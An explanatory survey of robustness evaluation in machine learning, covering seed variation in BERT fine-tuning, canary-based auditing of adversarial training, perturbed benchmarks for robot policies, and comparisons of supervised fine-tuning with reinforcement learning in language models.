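The 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure gave a similar result without any neural network. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rank correlation between their British and "non-British" results runs from 0.07 to 0.20, so the relationship is positive but weak. One of the scores used the standard rule, rather than random selection, to choose among correlated genetic variants. It did slightly better than the randomly selected scores on British data but no better on "non-British" data.

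### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI is the standard dataset for this task. A sentence that follows from another often repeats its words, so a model can do well on MNLI by treating overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. HANS is a stress test for such shortcuts. It uses pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same but the first sentence does not imply the second.

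Earlier experiments had found large differences between runs on small artificial tasks, whose training data deliberately left out certain cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for such differences with ordinary language data. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

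All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new MNLI examples. On the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. A model that guessed would get 50 percent. The results for the five kinds of sentence in this group were:

| Sentence type | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
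| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The better models did distinguish HANS pairs where the second sentence follows from pairs where it does not. Every model scored at least 93 percent on the pairs where it follows, for which word overlap gives the right answer. A model that raised its score on the other pairs just by answering "does not follow" more often would have lost accuracy on these.

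Every run failed on the passive sentences, so training more runs of the same kind would not have produced one that handled them well. A stress test can reveal a weakness that all the runs share, as well as one that only some have.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that small random influences determine which one it reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that handled overlapping words well and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low loss and higher loss between them.

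McCoy and colleagues also expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated with new seeds. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each model on MNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models again scored within about one point of each other on MNLI, but their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests. On many of those tests, models that shared a pretraining run had similar scores, so the pretraining seed also affected the scores. An evaluator who downloads one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning will miss the variation that comes from pretraining.

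The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. MNLI accuracy was more informative about some other perturbations, such as deliberate spelling errors, for which the correlation was about 0.4.

The seed also affected how much the models relied on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five pretrained models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all the resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate. They then measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was not noticeably higher or lower in the more accurate models.

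### Variation within a method and differences between methods

All these experiments support the claim that runs of the same training method vary. Testing a separate claim, that two methods differ on average, requires running each method several times and comparing the means.

Suppose two methods are equally good on pixelated images, and the scores of each vary between runs as much as the ResNet-50 scores did. If an evaluator trains one network with each method, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points, so a gap larger than 3.4 points will appear about one time in three. On clean images, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.14 points, and such a gap would be practically impossible. Evaluators who use clean-image scores to estimate how much the seed matters will therefore be far too confident that a robustness gap reflects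 a real difference between methods.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims in medical imaging that one method beats another by about 1 percent. When its calculations included a moderate amount of underspecification, such claims were very likely to be false, whatever the size of the test set.

Methods can differ in robustness even when results vary between runs. BiT's lead of almost 36 points over ResNet-50 on pixelated images is far too large to be due to the random seed, though BiT also has the higher nominal score. SGD's lead over Adam on noisy Imagenette photographs, averaged over three runs of each, is a better example of a robustness gap at nearly equal nominal performance.

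Le and Cao collected 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao then trained ten networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with different seeds. The networks' nominal accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, but at one perturbation size their certified robustness had a mean of 54.3 percent and a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

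The comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it does not refute the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas the papers propose methods designed to make robustness easier to prove, and the results of those methods may vary less between runs.

Le and Cao also split their 100 test images in half to check whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. For the MNIST networks, the correlation between certified robustness on the two halves was at least 0.97, so these networks did differ in robustness. For the networks that detect frost on Mars, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.58 at four of the six perturbation sizes, so much of the variation at those sizes may come from the small number of images. A developer who picks the best of several networks should measure its robustness again on new images.

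### Planted examples in adversarial training

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) compares three forms of adversarial training whose ordinary robustness scores are close. Madry training replaces each training image with a version altered to cause an error. TRADES adds a term to the objective to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. MART gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies.

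The usual measure for such methods is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them. In the main experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Jung and Szyller argue that we can learn little from this average about the images that are easiest to attack, so they planted "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels, to find weak points.

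They first trained a reference network on the CIFAR-10 training set and found the runner-up for each image, the wrong class with the highest score. They then estimated how small an attack could make the margin m, the correct class's lead over the runner-up:

s = m − ε‖∇m‖₁

Here ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel value, and ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rates at which the margin changes with each pixel value. Jung and Szyller used the 500 training images with the lowest s, 1 percent of the training set, as canaries. They changed each canary's label to its runner-up class and trained a new network.

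After training, they counted the canaries to which the network gave the planted label. They then attacked those images to see whether a small change would bring back the correct label, which they call recovery. These are the results for ResNet-18, with a last column that multiplies the two before it:

| Method | Robust accuracy (%) | Planted labels learned (%) | Recovered, of those learned (%) | Learned and recovered, of all 500 (%) |
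|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.3 | 67.4 | 91.1 | 61 |
| MART | 52.7 | 80.6 | 88.6 | 71 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 98.0 | 64.3 | 63 |

Robust accuracy differs by less than 3 points, but the recovery rate differs by up to 27. Jung and Szyller repeated the experiment with three seeds for Madry and TRADES. The mean recovery rate was 89.5 percent for Madry and 63.9 percent for TRADES, a difference of 25.6 points with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 31. Mean robust accuracy differed by 1 point. So for this network and dataset, the two methods differ on average in how they respond to the canaries.

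There is no such evidence about MART, which had only one run. Its recovery rate is 2.5 points below Madry's when canaries make up 1 percent of the training set, but 3.3 points above it when they make up 2 percent. These differences are similar in size to the variation between Madry's seeds.

The gap between Madry and TRADES is harder to interpret in terms of robustness. Unlike an ordinary attack, recovery turns a wrong answer into the right one, so a low recovery rate means that a network's false labels are hard to change, which is not obviously desirable. With TRADES, the network also learned nearly all the planted labels, compared with about two thirds with Madry training. The share of all canaries that were both learned and then recovered, given in the last column, is almost the same for the two methods.

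Another experiment by Jung and Szyller supports this doubt. Using Madry training, they repeated each canary ten times in the training data instead of once. The share of planted false labels that the network learned rose from 25 to 60 percent, while the recovery rate fell from 66 to 36 percent. Robust accuracy also fell, from 51.4 to 49.5 percent. The recovery rate can therefore fall because a network has memorised the false labels better, without any gain in robustness.

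Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. When Jung and Szyller chose the canaries at random, both methods learned few of the planted labels, yet the recovery rate was still 54 percent for TRADES and 85 percent for Madry.

To see whether planting creates the weakness, the researchers matched each canary in the Madry experiment with a similar training image that kept its correct label. The network assigned 24 percent of these control images to the runner-up class. Small changes restored the correct label for 99 percent of those misclassified images, and the changes were smaller on average than those the canaries needed. So even without planting, a small change can push some images across a class boundary. Planting makes the network more likely to misclassify such images, which lets the researchers measure the change needed to correct them.

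The canaries reveal fragile images that an average conceals, but they don't rank the methods. Each method had its own set of canaries, chosen with its own reference network, so the three recovery rates come from different sets of images. The difference between Madry and TRADES also didn't persist in other networks. With a small vision transformer, their recovery rates were nearly equal, at 63.7 and 63.4 percent. With EfficientNet, another image classifier, the order reversed, with 93.1 percent for Madry and 99.0 percent for TRADES.

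## Robot policies and simulated control

To compare two ways of training robot policies, the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, far more than is usual in robotics.

### Multitask pretraining against single-task training

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, taught a two-armed robot tasks such as turning a mug the right way up. Their policies learn by imitating demonstrations, most of which people recorded by steering a robot remotely. The researchers trained networks of the same design in two ways. In single-task training, the network learns only from demonstrations of one task. In multitask pretraining, it first trains on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which cover more than 500 of their institute's own tasks and include public robot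 data. The researchers then fine-tune it on the same demonstrations that the single-task network uses.

The people running the real robots did not know which policy was in control. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy once, in random order. Between attempts, they put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. In simulation, every policy started from the same set of arrangements. Testing models on the same cases is called paired evaluation. Each policy made 200 attempts per task and condition in simulation, and 50 on real robots.

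The perturbed simulations changed the lighting, textures and camera settings, and some also added irrelevant objects. On the real robots, the researchers either moved the task to a robot station not in its fine-tuning data or used unfamiliar objects and added clutter. The table compares the fine-tuned policies with the single-task policies on tasks from the pretraining data. It includes five perturbed tests on real robots. Three use unfamiliar objects, and the other two repeat two of those tasks at another station.

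| Result for the fine-tuned policy | Nominal | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better, simulation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Significantly worse, simulation | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Significantly better, real robots | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Significantly worse, real robots | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

Chance can't explain ten significant results in simulation. Each task's test had at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, so 16 tasks would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The real robots show no such increase under perturbation, but with 50 attempts per policy, only large differences reach significance.

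Pooled success rates are better evidence of a robustness gap than a count of significant results, because a small change can push a difference over the significance threshold. Across all 16 simulated tasks, the fine-tuned policies' lead also widened under perturbation, because their success rate dropped less. They were already significantly better in the pooled nominal results, but nominal tests of each task separately showed no significant difference in 12 of the 16.

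Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained network's pooled success rate in simulation was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single-task policies, both with and without perturbations.

In the nominal simulation, the fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in 33.5 percent of attempts, compared with 68.5 percent for the single-task policy. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out, which did not happen under perturbation. Barreiros and colleagues linked such delays to demonstrations that begin with the robot standing still. When they removed these idle moments from the pretraining data, the robot started sooner, but the pretrained network performed the wrong task more often. Under perturbation, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the single-task policy at stacking plates, and the researchers found no clear pattern in its failures.

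A programming error caused some of the pretraining data to be rescaled with constants meant for other datasets. The researchers noticed only after the evaluations, then corrected the error and repeated some of the simulated tests. The corrected model performed about the same under nominal conditions but better under perturbation, so a developer who ran only the nominal test would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

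### Scores near zero and differences between simulation and reality

The researchers also tested five long simulated tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as sorting fruit and vegetables into separate containers. The fine-tuned policies had significantly higher success rates on three of the five tasks under nominal conditions, but on only one when conditions were perturbed. By this measure, their advantage seems to shrink when conditions are perturbed.

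But success rates under perturbation were so low that they left little room for a difference. The researchers also measured the share of each task's steps that the robot completed. By this measure, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better on four of the five tasks in both conditions. Partial credit can reveal differences between policies that nearly always fail to finish.

A simulated test can also hide a difference that appears on real robots, even when nothing is deliberately perturbed. In the task of putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, the single-task policy succeeded in 13.5 percent of simulated attempts and the fine-tuned policy in 9 percent. On the real robot, the single-task policy succeeded in 44 percent of attempts and the fine-tuned policy in 82 percent.

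The simulator stopped every attempt after a fixed time, while the people supervising the real robot let it continue as long as it was making progress. Applying the simulator's time limit to the real attempts reduces the success rates to 20 and 70 percent, so the limit explains only part of the discrepancy. The fine-tuned policy also tended to pause at the start of simulated attempts but rarely did on the real robot.

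The study's confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs, which the researchers say would be very expensive to measure. Each test compares one trained policy from each method. The number of tasks partly makes up for this. Every task had its own fine-tuned policy and its own single-task policy, so one lucky run could not produce ten significant results. But all the fine-tuned policies started from the same pretrained network, so if that network was unusually good or bad, it would have affected all of them, just as the pretraining seed affected whole groups of BERT models.

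### Equal scores on LIBERO

Many robotics researchers test their policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Several of these models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts on the 40 standard tasks, so their scores on these tasks hardly distinguish them. Researchers have therefore built perturbed versions of the benchmark, including LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus in 2025 and LIBERO-MOR in 2026.

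Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 perturbed tasks for *LIBERO-Plus* by changing the camera position, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. The table gives success rates for six of the ten models they tested. The last column covers all seven kinds of perturbation.

| Model | Nominal (%) | Camera (%) | Arm start (%) | Layout (%) | Image noise (%) | All perturbed (%) |
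|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 42.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 61.6 |

The nominal scores of UniVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera differ by only 0.1 points, but their perturbed scores differ by 12.9. UniVLA has the lower total but does better when the arm starts in an unusual position.

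π0 beats π0-FAST by 8.7 points on the nominal tasks but trails it by 8 on the perturbed ones, mainly because π0 usually fails when the camera moves. Models that tie on the nominal tasks can also tie on the perturbed ones. For example, RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), scores almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT on both.

These are published models that differ in architecture, training data and sensors, so the gaps between their scores are weak evidence about training methods. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT are easier to compare because they differ mainly in whether the model receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera adds 1.8 points to the nominal score and 46 points to the score when the main camera moves. The perturbation moves only the main camera, so a model with a wrist camera still has one familiar view. When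 Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts.

### Robustness from ignoring an input

Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other perturbations. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models made little use of the instructions, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. Its success rate barely changed on the group of tasks that involve picking up a named object. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still reached for the original object.

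A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, because the goal stays the same. To check whether the policy uses an instruction, an evaluator also needs cases where a different instruction requires a different action.

The layout tests had a similar problem. Several models did almost as well when the researchers added irrelevant objects, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object. The first result suggests that the models could recognise the target, but they may have learned where it usually is rather than what it looks like.

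### Perturbations in combination

Testing one perturbation at a time can also make a policy look too robust. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on every pair of six perturbations and ran 2,000 attempts for each combination. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with no perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of the two, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. They measured the interaction with a covariance, which is negative exactly when

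s₁₁ / s₀₀ < (s₁₀ / s₀₀) × (s₀₁ / s₀₀).

Suppose a moved camera alone leaves a policy with 60 percent of its nominal success rate, and image noise alone leaves it with 80 percent. If the effects multiplied, the policy would keep 48 percent with both. A negative covariance means it keeps less than that. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so an evaluator who multiplies the results of separate tests will overestimate how well this policy performs under several problems at once.

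### How one perturbation can widen a gap

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, which tied at 95 percent in the nominal test, are two of the seven models that Chen and colleagues put through the 22 perturbations of LIBERO-MOR, each at three severities. The table breaks down their success rates and adds a third model, CogACT:

| Test | GR00T-N1.7 (%) | AVA-VLA (%) | CogACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
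| All perturbed | 57.4 | 49.7 | 58.3 |
| Vision | 57.1 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Language | 55.0 | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Position sensors | 53.5 | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| Motor commands | 55.8 | 52.4 | 57.1 |
| Scene | 72.1 | 64.9 | 73.8 |

AVA-VLA had a higher nominal score than CogACT but a much lower perturbed score. Its nominal lead was only two successes in 200 attempts, so this is better described as a nominal tie than a true reversal. Across all seven models, the nominal score was a fairly good guide to the perturbed ranking. π0.5 had the highest score on both measures, and UniVLA had the lowest.

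One perturbation, which adds one or more distracting clauses to the original instruction, accounts for more than a third of the 7.7-point gap between GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA. Averaged over the three severities, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63 percent of these attempts and AVA-VLA in 1.3 percent. Each perturbation makes up 1/22 of the total, so this one contributes 2.8 points. The average gap over the other 21 perturbations is about 5.1 points.

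OpenVLA-OFT also failed almost completely when the instruction contained a distracting clause, although it handled rewording and spelling errors fairly well. This is evidence against the idea that it ignores language, since an extra clause could not harm a policy that never used the instruction. It probably uses some of the wording without reliably identifying the request. Its language score in LIBERO-Plus, about 80 percent, did not reveal this severe weakness.

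When the position sensors failed, severity mattered as much as the choice of perturbation. At the mildest setting, the simulator replaced 10 percent of the readings with the previous value, and TBD-VLA succeeded in 68 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 69.5 percent. At the strongest setting, it replaced every reading with zero, and TBD-VLA's success rate fell to 0.5 percent, while π0.5's was 70.5 percent.

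### An unexplained loss at mild severities

Some of the drops in LIBERO-MOR are suspiciously large. JPEG compression at quality 90, which is hardly visible to people, lowered success rates by 33.5 percentage points for GR00T-N1.7, 34 for AVA-VLA and 22.5 for π0.5. Stronger perturbations sometimes did much less harm. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5 percent of attempts with one irrelevant object in the scene but in 93 percent with five, close to its 97 percent without perturbations. With 200 attempts per setting, the difference between one object and five is very unlikely to be due to chance.

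Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals may come from chance or from lucky effects on the robot's path, but they don't explain the large losses at mild settings. Something else in the perturbed runs may have lowered the scores. They could check this by running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero, which should reproduce the nominal score.

The gap between GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA is more trustworthy than either model's drop in success rate. Under mild compression, their success rates were only half a point apart, so any hidden fault seems to have affected both about equally. Such a fault could not explain why one model usually succeeds and the other almost always fails when the instruction contains a distracting clause.

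These doubts also make it hard to judge whether newer policies are more robust. The seven models in LIBERO-MOR include several from 2026, and all lost between 34 and 45 points. But these drops are not comparable with those on LIBERO-Plus, as two models tested on both benchmarks show. UniVLA dropped by 52 points on LIBERO-Plus and 39 on LIBERO-MOR, while OpenVLA-OFT, in a version trained on all 40 tasks together, dropped by 30 and 44. Even UniVLA's nominal score differed, at 95.2 percent in one study and 79 percent in the other. To measure progress, researchers would have to run old and new policies on the same benchmark with the same settings.

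### Training policies to withstand perturbations

The most direct way to improve a model's score on perturbed tasks is to train it on perturbed examples. Fei and colleagues continued training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations, generated with the same software that creates their perturbed test tasks. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. The score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent when the arm started in an unusual position. Because the same software produced the training and test perturbations, the improvement may not extend to other kinds of change.

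Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, instead changed the training objective. Their method continues training an existing policy by reinforcement learning, with noise added to its observations and actions. It minimises

L = L_RL + α · E[ min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G) ] + β · E[ ‖μ(s) − μ_old(s)‖² ].

L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after observing s. The second term penalises policies whose choices change sharply when the observation changes slightly, and G caps this penalty. The third term limits how far the average action μ(s) can move from the previous policy's average. The constants α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

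To justify the penalties, the researchers derive an upper limit on how much reward the policy can lose compared with an expert. The limit is proportional to

H · L_f^H · (ε₀ + Σδᵢ + λε + σ√d).

Here H is the number of steps, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a deviation. The policy's initial difference from the expert is ε₀, and the size of its i-th update is δᵢ. The policy's sensitivity to the observation is λ, the largest observation error is ε, and the strength of the noise in each of the d motor commands is σ. If L_f is 1.05 and the task has 100 steps, L_f^H is about 130, so small errors could in principle grow very large.

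The term λε is a good reason to penalise sensitivity to observations. The argument for limiting the updates is weaker, because the motor-noise term σ√d is the same for every policy and the formula's limit is lowest when the policy makes no updates and so learns nothing. The formula therefore does not show that small updates make the final policy more resistant to motor noise.

In tests on LIBERO, the improvements were mostly small:

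| Method | Altered images (%) | Motor noise (%) | Rotated images and motor noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA, gradually increasing noise | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

The first column averages results over five ways of altering the images. On three of them, all four methods succeeded in more than 92 percent of attempts, which left little room for improvement. RobustVLA's advantage over OpenVLA-OFT comes mostly from rotated images, where RobustVLA succeeded in 82.6 percent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 75.1 percent.

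In the combined test, RobustVLA with its two penalties scored only half a point above RIPT-VLA. The version that gradually increased the noise during training scored another 3.4 points higher. Zhang and colleagues tabulate single averages with no measure of variation between training runs, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences would persist if they repeated the training.

### Extra training in the nominal environment

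Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained agents on nine simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each method. After training, they changed the physics. For example, in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they made the pole longer.

The agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. An ordinary agent adjusts this estimate towards

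r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. The robust agent also acts in the nominal environment during training. But at each update, the researchers calculate what the next state would be in three versions of the simulator, such as three pole lengths, and use the worst result:

r + γ minₚ Q(s′ₚ, a′ₚ).

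Here p stands for the version of the simulator. The agent therefore learns to prefer actions that work acceptably in all three versions. The robust agents earned more reward than the ordinary ones in all nine tasks when tested on changed physics that neither had encountered in training. The researchers also compared them under nominal conditions in two of the tasks, and there the robust agents were competitive.

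Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether the robust agent did better only because it used more data, since each of its updates uses three possible next states instead of one. They gave the ordinary agent three times as many training episodes on two of the tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. Its performance under changed physics did not improve and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment.

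The variety of the data did not explain the advantage either. The researchers trained another agent in all three versions of the simulator but averaged its learning errors instead of using the worst case. The robust agent still did significantly better on both tasks.

The agent's robustness depended on which versions the researchers chose for training. They originally trained it on pendulums of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and later replaced the longest with one of 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres. Performance on unseen pendulums of 1.5 to 1.7 metres improved as the replacement came closer to those lengths. The worst-case method prepared the agent for longer pendulums because the researchers already knew that length would change.

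## Language models: fine-tuning and alignment training

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a general model, and further training teaches it to solve problems, follow instructions and behave acceptably. The further training mostly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (words or pieces of words), training minimises

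−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which makes each token of the example more probable given the text before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A common form of RL, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the weight

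Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

In 2025, Chu and colleagues reported that models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did well on tasks like those in their training data but often failed when the rules changed, while models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) handled the changes better. Their paper's title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan. Later studies traced much of the difference to which examples researchers chose for SFT and how long they trained on them.

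### Renamed moves in a puzzle

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each of the 3,981 SFT examples paired a position on a small grid with one box with a good move found by a search program. The prompt always used the names up, down, left and right for the moves.

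In the perturbed tests, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The puzzle and its goal stayed the same. The researchers also trained models on varied names, using four random words for the moves in each example and explaining them in the prompt. The table gives success rates:

| Model and training | Usual names (%) | Letters (%) | Numbers (%) | Mixed symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
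| Llama, SFT with fixed names | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, SFT with varied names | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| Qwen, SFT with fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, SFT with varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen, RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 |

The two Llama models differ by one point on the usual test and by at least 85 points on every perturbed one. To find out why the model trained on fixed names failed, Lin and colleagues told it to answer with numbers but scored its answers as if the old names still applied. Under that scoring, it was right 90 percent of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. The robot policies that reached for the usual object whatever the instruction had a similar fault.

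Training on varied names fixed only this weakness. On a larger grid with two boxes, the Llama model trained on fixed names succeeded in 8 percent of attempts and the one trained on varied names in 12 percent. With both varied names and written reasoning in the examples, success rose to 30 percent.

For each method, Lin and colleagues reported scores from the saved version of the model with the best average over the test conditions, which probably inflates all the scores. That can't explain a difference between 0 and 89 percent, but it makes the smaller differences less certain. The comparison with RL is also incomplete, because the main results include no RL model trained on varied names. RL also brought Llama to only 43 percent on the usual test, so the two methods don't tie on that test for Llama. The experiment shows that SFT need not cause this failure, but not which method would be more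 robust if both had equally varied data.

### Equal scores in mathematics

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which RL and SFT led to nearly equal scores in mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For RL, the model generated eight solutions to each problem. For SFT, the researchers used one correct solution per problem, when they could obtain one, from either a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or the model they had just trained with RL.

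They then tested every model on five mathematics benchmarks and on twelve benchmarks of other reasoning, including science questions and planning. (A new subject is a shift in the task and not strictly a perturbation.)

| Training | Mathematics (average score) | Other reasoning (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.7 | 33.8 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 |
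| SFT on the larger model's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 |

The three trained models score within about a point of each other in mathematics, but the RL model leads by 5.1 and 8.9 points elsewhere. Much of that lead may reflect the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, the RL model scored 45.7 percent and the model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would get about 10 percent, so a score near 1 suggests that the scoring program could not read the format of the answers. A related benchmark, MMLU-Pro+, shows the same pattern. Without these two benchmarks, the RL model's lead shrinks to 1.6 and 3.0 points. Answering in the wrong format is still a failure, but it is probably easier to correct than poor reasoning.

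Hou and colleagues argue that matching the two methods by the number of questions is unfair to SFT, because RL learns from eight solutions per question. When they gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,600, most of the gap disappeared. They then matched the total number of solutions by adding about 98,600 with wrong final answers, reasoning that many of the intermediate steps were still right. SFT on the RL model's solutions then scored 43.7 on other reasoning tasks, almost the same as RL. Mathematics scores remained comparable.

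The amount of training was not the main reason. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of solutions to use about as much computation, the models did worse on other reasoning than with the full set. The source of the solutions also mattered, since SFT on the same number of solutions from the larger model scored only 36.7. The version of SFT that matched RL therefore had to imitate a model already trained with RL, which limits its use as a replacement for RL.

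Hou and colleagues also claim that SFT can generalise better than RL. Their best mixture, with 90 percent of the solutions from the RL model and 10 percent from the larger one, scored 44.4 against RL's 43.8. Each score has a standard error (the typical error from using a limited set of questions) of about 0.4 points, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. They also chose this mixture from several using the same scores. With another starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. These results support a tie, but even that could change with new seeds, because the researchers did not measure variation between training runs.

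### Rare methods of solution

Additional solutions to the same problem may help because they contain different methods. Hou and colleagues used another language model to label the methods in each solution, such as factoring or proof by contradiction, and found 138. In the dataset with one solution per problem from the RL model, 101 of these methods appeared at least 100 times. In the dataset with eight, 132 did. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often when answering questions in other subjects.

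They then proved that, in a simplified model, unequal coverage can lead to similar standard test scores but different robustness. The model is a network with a single attention layer, the component that determines how much each part of the text contributes to the output. Each question has K correct methods. One is common in the SFT examples and the rest are rare. After one training step with either SFT or RL, the probability of a wrong answer on questions like those in training is at most (log K)/K, which is close to zero when K is large.

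The new test questions each contain the clue for only one method. Let p be that method's share of the SFT examples for the question. For large K, the theorem gives these results:

| Method needed | Error rate after RL | Result after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the examples, p ≥ 1/log K | At most of order 1/K³ | Error rate at most of order 1/K³ |
| Rare in the examples, p ≤ 1/K | At most of order 1/K³ | Success rate at most 1/2 |

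Ordinary questions do not reveal the difference because any of the K methods will solve them, so a model that has learned only the common method still answers them correctly.

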